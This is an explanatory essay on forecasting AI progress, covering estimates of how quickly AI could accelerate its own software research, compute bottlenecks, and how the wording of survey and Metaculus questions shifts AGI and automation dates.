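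The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months and λ were 1.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. In practice, software efficiency must eventually reach some limit, but it could rise enormously before then.

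#### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency has tripled each year, and that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. Efficiency has therefore doubled about as often as research effort, so r is about 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

Their paper also lists other estimates of software progress, which give widely different values of r. If effort triples every year, progress of 2.5 times a year gives an r of 0.8 (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 3), and progress of 10 times a year gives 2.1. The lower rate covers only the first stage of training, while the higher one covers all the methods developers use. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought used a median r of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The data are consistent both with rapid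 acceleration and with research that gradually slows.

### The objection from fixed computing power

The calculation of r assumes that AI researchers can replace everything else that research uses. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a shortage of it could create the bottleneck problem that economists describe. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million AI researchers with no more chips than before would spend most of their time waiting to run one.

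Some argue that better researchers need fewer experiments. According to Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a brilliant team could plausibly make anywhere from three to a thousand times as much progress from the same data. The advantage would be small if breakthroughs depend on a long series of routine results, and large if people regularly overlook opportunities in results they already have. The essay predicts that AI will master progressively harder research tasks over several years, but that limits on hardware and data will reduce the effect on its own development. Economists have tried to estimate how well researchers can substitute for the computing power used in experiments, but their findings are inconclusive.

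A related objection is that better software may need more computing power before it is any use. Some of the methods behind recent progress help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is computing power for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because T is still 10. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models only because they expected more chips each year. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work without that growth.

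The world's total computing power for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips. This feedback loop works more slowly than improvements to software, because companies have to build factories, power stations and data centres. It can also run into political opposition. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

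### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress is already speeding up further AI progress. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks. Their data suggest that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a model that scores 4.5 points higher at least doubles research effort. Each point must therefore increase research effort by roughly 15%.

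To estimate the real figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI made engineers no more productive at the start of this period and four times as productive at the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so an improvement of 4.5 points would raise research effort by only 48%. Progress would therefore slow down without more people or chips.

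The fourfold gain comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would come to only 4.4% a point. Engineers are also only one input to research, so making them faster speeds up research by a smaller amount.

But the 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. If software efficiency were improving tenfold a year and r were 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%. The estimate is also an average over 16 points, and the newest models probably contribute more per point than the early ones did. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration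 at present, and it is of little use for predicting 2027.

Acceleration might also begin and then stop. AI helps most with the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. If two stages of building a model each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total requirement falls by only 45%. Improving the same stage further would hardly reduce it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which would end unless AI also began to improve the other stage.

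Forecasters disagree about how likely a lasting acceleration is. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions) about effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. The median expert gave a 20% chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. But he was predicting full automation, which a company could achieve without tripling the speed of progress.

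### From better research to broader abilities

A system that keeps getting better at AI research could remain poor at other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to keep advancing its own development. AI could then make extraordinary progress in software, mathematics and other subjects where a computer can check the answers, while its work for patients or clients improved slowly.

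Broad abilities might lag because fields such as psychotherapy lack records that better algorithms cannot supply. The small experiments in which training on mathematics improved performance in coding but not in law or medicine also suggest such a lag.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a short interval between an automated coder and superintelligence, which assumes that the gap between automating AI research and automating other professions closes quickly. That could happen if automated researchers worked on closing it. Developers already train models for particular industries, and an AI company with the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers could do this for many professions at once. A bigger change would come from an algorithm that lets a model learn from very few examples and keep updating its weights while in use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover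 such an algorithm while optimizing only its benchmark scores. A hospital could then teach the model as it teaches a new doctor, without waiting for the developer to collect millions of cases.

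## How the choice of threshold changes a forecast

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is mid-2028. AI researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every human occupation by 2098. Both forecasts could be right, because Kokotajlo's covers only one kind of work. But the difference in generality explains only part of the 70-year gap. The wording of a question can change the answer by decades even when the generality stays the same.

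### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. They used two versions of the question of when AI will outperform people at everything:

- High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
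- Full automation of labour exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to both versions to ignore advantages that people have simply because they are human, as in jury service, and to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for the version about all tasks and in 2116 for the version about all occupations.

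This is odd, because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines could do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. The same gap has appeared in all four surveys.

| Survey | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
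| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's dates for this round come from a press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The respondents answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed. About 10% of the people invited took part, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws on.

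### Why are the dates so far apart?

Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the other version may have allowed for wars or bans. But they would have had to expect an extraordinary amount of disruption to add 69 years.

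When asked about occupations, respondents may also have pictured physical work that they left out when they thought about tasks, or assumed, despite the instructions, that employers had to adopt the machines. An occupation is more than a list of tasks, so some gap is reasonable, but "every task" should include handling most of the exceptions.

The order of the questions may also explain the later dates for occupations. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered four specific ones and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well choose a later date. AI Impacts could test this by asking some people the task question after the same exercise, and others the occupation question without it.

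The two dates make little sense together if taken literally. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether the respondents expect AI to do everything better than people for several generations before it can do every job. AI would also be doing the AI research during that time. It seems more likely that most respondents had no worked-out view and that the wording of the questions shaped their answers.

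The format of the answer also matters. Half of the respondents in 2023 named the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Both groups used the same definition, so the difference cannot come from the level of generality they were forecasting.

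AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of one median. It combines the answers to the two versions of the question and gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range conveys the uncertainty better, but averaging the two answers does not show which is more accurate.

### Forecasts for single occupations

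The 2016 survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covered four occupations, including AI researcher. For the other three, the even-chance dates were 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. Respondents put the automation of all occupations 122 years away, so they expected machines to be capable of some very common jobs more than a century before the last one. The date for all occupations does not show this on its own.

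When asked in 2023 which occupations would be automated last, respondents most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). By contrast, Kokotajlo and others now expect AI to automate coding and AI research before most other work. The respondents may have had the job of AI researcher in mind because they had just considered it, and people tend to know the difficulties of their own job best.

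Their forecasts for individual tasks are not fully consistent either. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to research and write a good machine-learning paper in 19. They gave 27 years for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, three years longer than for "every task". This is partly defensible, because the definition compares machines with human workers, and no human has solved the problem yet. But a forecaster who means "every task" should check that date against the forecast for the hardest task on the list.

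### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting website that scores its users and combines their predictions, giving more weight to users with better records. Two of its most popular questions are when someone will build "weakly general" AI and when someone will build the "first general" AI. Each question has four criteria.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass as human in a typed conversation, at the standard of the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass as human for two hours with judges who try to expose it, using text, images and audio |
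| Language or knowledge | Resolve at least 90% of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun | Average 90% on an exam in many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Problem-solving | Match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
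| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

In late July 2026, Metaculus's median forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI. The second requires a much broader range of abilities, including skill with physical objects, but its date is only about four years later. The forecasters apparently expect robotics and the other missing abilities to follow quickly.

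Both questions also require a single "unified" system. Andy Matuschak quotes the rules, which bar developers from simply assembling the system from parts specialised for each test. A collection like the one in Drexler's services model would therefore fail, even if it could do everything on the list. By contrast, both AI Impacts definitions refer to "machines" and do not require one machine to do everything.

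Neither Metaculus question has a criterion about paid work. An AI could satisfy all four criteria for weakly general AI and still be unable to hold any job, because none of them requires it to follow a project for weeks or take responsibility for a result. A system could also have the abilities but fail on a technicality, such as having seen more than ten SAT exams in training, as a model trained on much of the web probably has. The forecast date therefore partly depends on whether anyone will build and test a system under the right conditions.

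Metaculus forecasts have also moved considerably while the criteria stayed the same. Scott Alexander's June 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* traces the median forecast for the weaker question. It began at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, rose by about 15 years, and then dropped sharply in spring 2022, when Google and DeepMind published papers on the models PaLM and Gato. Alexander found little in the news to justify some of these changes. Someone comparing forecasts from different years can therefore mistake a change of mood for a difference in threshold.

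### The most demanding definition

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much higher standard, under which AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 from the institute's panel of experts and 2047 from superforecasters. The panel answered in April and May 2026.

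These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median answer was an 80% chance that by then most of the panel would agree it existed. If that means an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%. Medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly, but the unconditional even-chance date must be some years after 2050. Comparing 2050 with the Metaculus date of 2032 would therefore mix a conditional forecast with an unconditional one.

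Forecasters can disagree widely even when the definition is precise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the panel's 2025 forecasts of whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave only 30%. They were all forecasting the same event, so they must have disagreed about AI itself.

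A loose definition lets people disagree about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for, but did not specify how wide the range must be. In this small sample, about 22% said such a system already existed, and another 24% expected one within two years.

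### Where an automated profession would count

For his own forecast in *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and he gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. The table shows whether a system that did all of a tax adviser's work and nothing else would meet each of the main thresholds.

| Threshold | Median or even-chance date | Would the tax system meet it? |
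|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | 2028 | No, unless it also passed the four tests |
| Metaculus, first general | 2032 | No, unless it also passed the four tests, including the model car |
| Alexander, 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | No |
| AI Impacts, every task | 2042 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), if before 2100 | No |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | 2098 | No, though it would make one occupation automatable |

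The answer is no in every row. Tax advisers, lawyers or accountants could lose all their work to AI without any of these thresholds being met. The thresholds suit people who want to know about AGI, but they are a poor guide to when a particular profession will change. The survey's questions about single occupations come closest to providing one.

The dates in the table also do not get later in proportion to generality. The AI Impacts dates are 56 years apart for two almost equally general thresholds, while the Metaculus dates are four years apart for two quite different levels. Alexander's requirement is lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's, and his date is about 16 years earlier, but he is one person and the institute's figure is the median of a panel. To measure the effect of generality properly, researchers would have to ask similar groups about several levels at the same time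 and in the same format.

### "It needs AGI, so it is decades away"

The 2020 essay that proposed the term "artificial expert intelligence" describes a mistake that its writer called the AGI fallacy. It has three steps:

1. X needs AGI.
2. AGI is Z years away.
3. So X is Z years away.

The writer's example of X was a five-minute video of a photorealistic person talking. To make one, a computer has to write the words, produce the voice and move the face convincingly. Within a few years, companies were selling videos of this kind, using a separate model for each of these tasks. Making such a video might seem to require general intelligence, and someone who thought so and expected AGI in 50 years would have put off worrying about fake videos for 50 years.

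When a forecast treats success at one task as the threshold for general intelligence, its weak point is usually the assumption that the task requires general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 18 years later but could not hold a conversation. The claims that translation and image recognition were AI-complete failed in much the same way.

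The conclusion would not follow even if the first step were true. If X needs AGI, X cannot come before AGI, but it could come long after. For example, an AI doctor might need general intelligence, but the law might not allow AI doctors until ten years after AGI arrives.

AI researchers mostly avoided this mistake when AI Impacts asked them about specific tasks. In 2016 they gave a median date of 2023 for AI that could write a high-school history essay, 38 years before their date for AI that could do every task. Alexander judged that AI had achieved 11 of the survey's 32 milestones by mid-2023. The 2016 forecasts for milestones that had come due were too early about as often as too late.

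The respondents' forecasts were much less accurate for tasks that seem to need exceptional intelligence. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition, in 2051, and to prove publishable theorems in 2066, five years after they expected it to be able to do every task. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems. We cannot tell why the respondents chose 2051, but they may have believed that difficult mathematics needs something close to AGI.

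Alexander suspects that some forecasts are late simply because people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date is. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022, respondents expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although by Alexander's grading it had reached that level in 2019. About three months after the survey, ChatGPT achieved five more milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

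Even if a technology does not require AGI, that alone does not justify forecasting an early date for it. Robotaxis did not need AGI, but they spread much more slowly than some forecasts predicted.

### "It can do this, so AGI must be near"

The opposite mistake is to treat success in one field as a sign that success everywhere will soon follow. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Hofstadter's prediction rests on the same belief, but he reasoned in the other direction and concluded that success at chess must be far away because AGI was. Hinton made the error on a smaller scale when he went from reading images to a forecast about the whole occupation of radiology.

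Success in one field can still be evidence about AGI. Its strength depends on how likely the success would have been if AGI were not near. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and a system then passes an impressive test. If AGI is that near, such a pass had a 90% chance of happening. The forecaster can use Bayes' rule, which compares how well each possibility predicted the result:

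- If a pass had a 60% chance even with AGI further away, the new probability is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%.
- If it had only a 10% chance in that case, the new probability is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

A purpose-built chess program belongs with the first case, because developers can build one without making progress in any other field. A general-purpose model that learns unfamiliar games without special training is stronger evidence, though probably still well short of the second case. The evidence is also weaker if developers chose the field because it was easy to train models in, as they did with mathematics and coding.

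### Two routes to a transformed society

The AGI fallacy does the most damage when X is the transformation of society. AGI could bring that about, but so could a less general system that was good at the right things. A forecaster can combine the two routes with a short formula:

P(transformation) = P(AGI) + (1 − P(AGI)) × P(transformation without AGI)

Suppose there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date and, if AGI does not arrive, a 25% chance that less general systems transform society by then. The chance that AI transforms society by that date is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 40%. Adding 20% and 25% would give 45%, which is too high because the 25% applies only to the 80% of cases without AGI. The formula assumes that AGI, if it arrives, would transform society by the same date. If it had an even chance of doing so in time, the total would be 0.10 + 0.20, or 30%.

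A forecaster who ignored the second route would answer 20%, half the correct total. The relative error is largest for people who doubt that AGI is near, as the next table shows. The table keeps the chance of transformation without AGI at 25%.

| Chance of AGI by the date | Total if one ignores less general systems | Total with both routes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 63% |
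| 80% | 80% | 85% |

The mistake also changes the expected date. If the 20% and 25% in the example apply to the next ten years and the yearly chances stay constant, there is an even chance of transformation within about 14 years. If AGI were the only route, it would take about 31 years to reach an even chance. A government that planned for the later date could be badly unprepared, even if its AGI forecast was correct.

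The 25% is invented, and a realistic figure depends on what counts as a transformation. It should be higher for a change like electricity than for one like the industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's standard. It should also account for AGI having failed to arrive, because in many of those cases AI will have progressed more slowly than people hoped, and less general systems will probably be weaker too. A forecaster who estimated their effects from the fastest current trends would get too high a total from the formula.

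### Writing a better question

AI researchers answered a more careful question in 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the question defined human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The relevant tasks are those in O\*NET, an American government database of occupations. Because the definition counts what machines can do collectively, many specialised systems could meet it together.

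The share of tasks an AI can do doesn't determine how many occupations it can fully automate. Suppose an economy has ten occupations with ten tasks each. One AI can do nine tasks in every occupation, and another can do every task in nine occupations. Both can do 90% of the tasks, but the first can't fully automate any occupation and the second can automate nine. A forecasting question about jobs should therefore be based on the number of occupations automated, with a stated rule for whether each one counts equally or in proportion to the number of people who work in it.

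A question about tax advisers could cover breadth, performance, autonomy, cost and deployment as follows.

| What to state | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Breadth | One AI system receives 1,000 cases drawn at random from a year of British tax advisers' work, including the unusual ones. |
| Performance | Expert judges, who do not know who did the work, rate it at least as good as a median adviser's in at least half of the cases, and serious errors are no more common. |
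| Autonomy | The system may refer up to 1% of cases to a person, and nobody checks the rest before the client receives them. |
| Cost | The total cost, including the cases it refers, is below what advisers charge for the same work. |
| Deployment | In a separate question: when will such systems handle half of all paid tax advice in Britain? |

Small changes to these terms can change a forecast a great deal. If the limit on referrals were zero, one strange case could delay the answer by years, even after the profession had lost nearly all its jobs. If the question allowed a person to check everything, today's general-purpose models might come much closer to passing. A question that covers more than one kind of work should also state how long the tasks take, as Ngo's t-AGI scale does.

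Forecasters need to ask about deployment separately because AI can be able to do a job long before it is widely used for it. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander forecasts a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will last less than three years and a 50% chance that it will last less than ten. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give dates a decade apart if one is forecasting ability and the other deployment.

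Forecasters should also test a question before relying on the answers. Grace explains in *FAQ* that AI Impacts asks test respondents to say aloud what they think each question means. It also gives different versions of some questions to random groups. If two versions are supposed to mean the same thing but the answers differ by decades, forecasters have little reason to trust either date.
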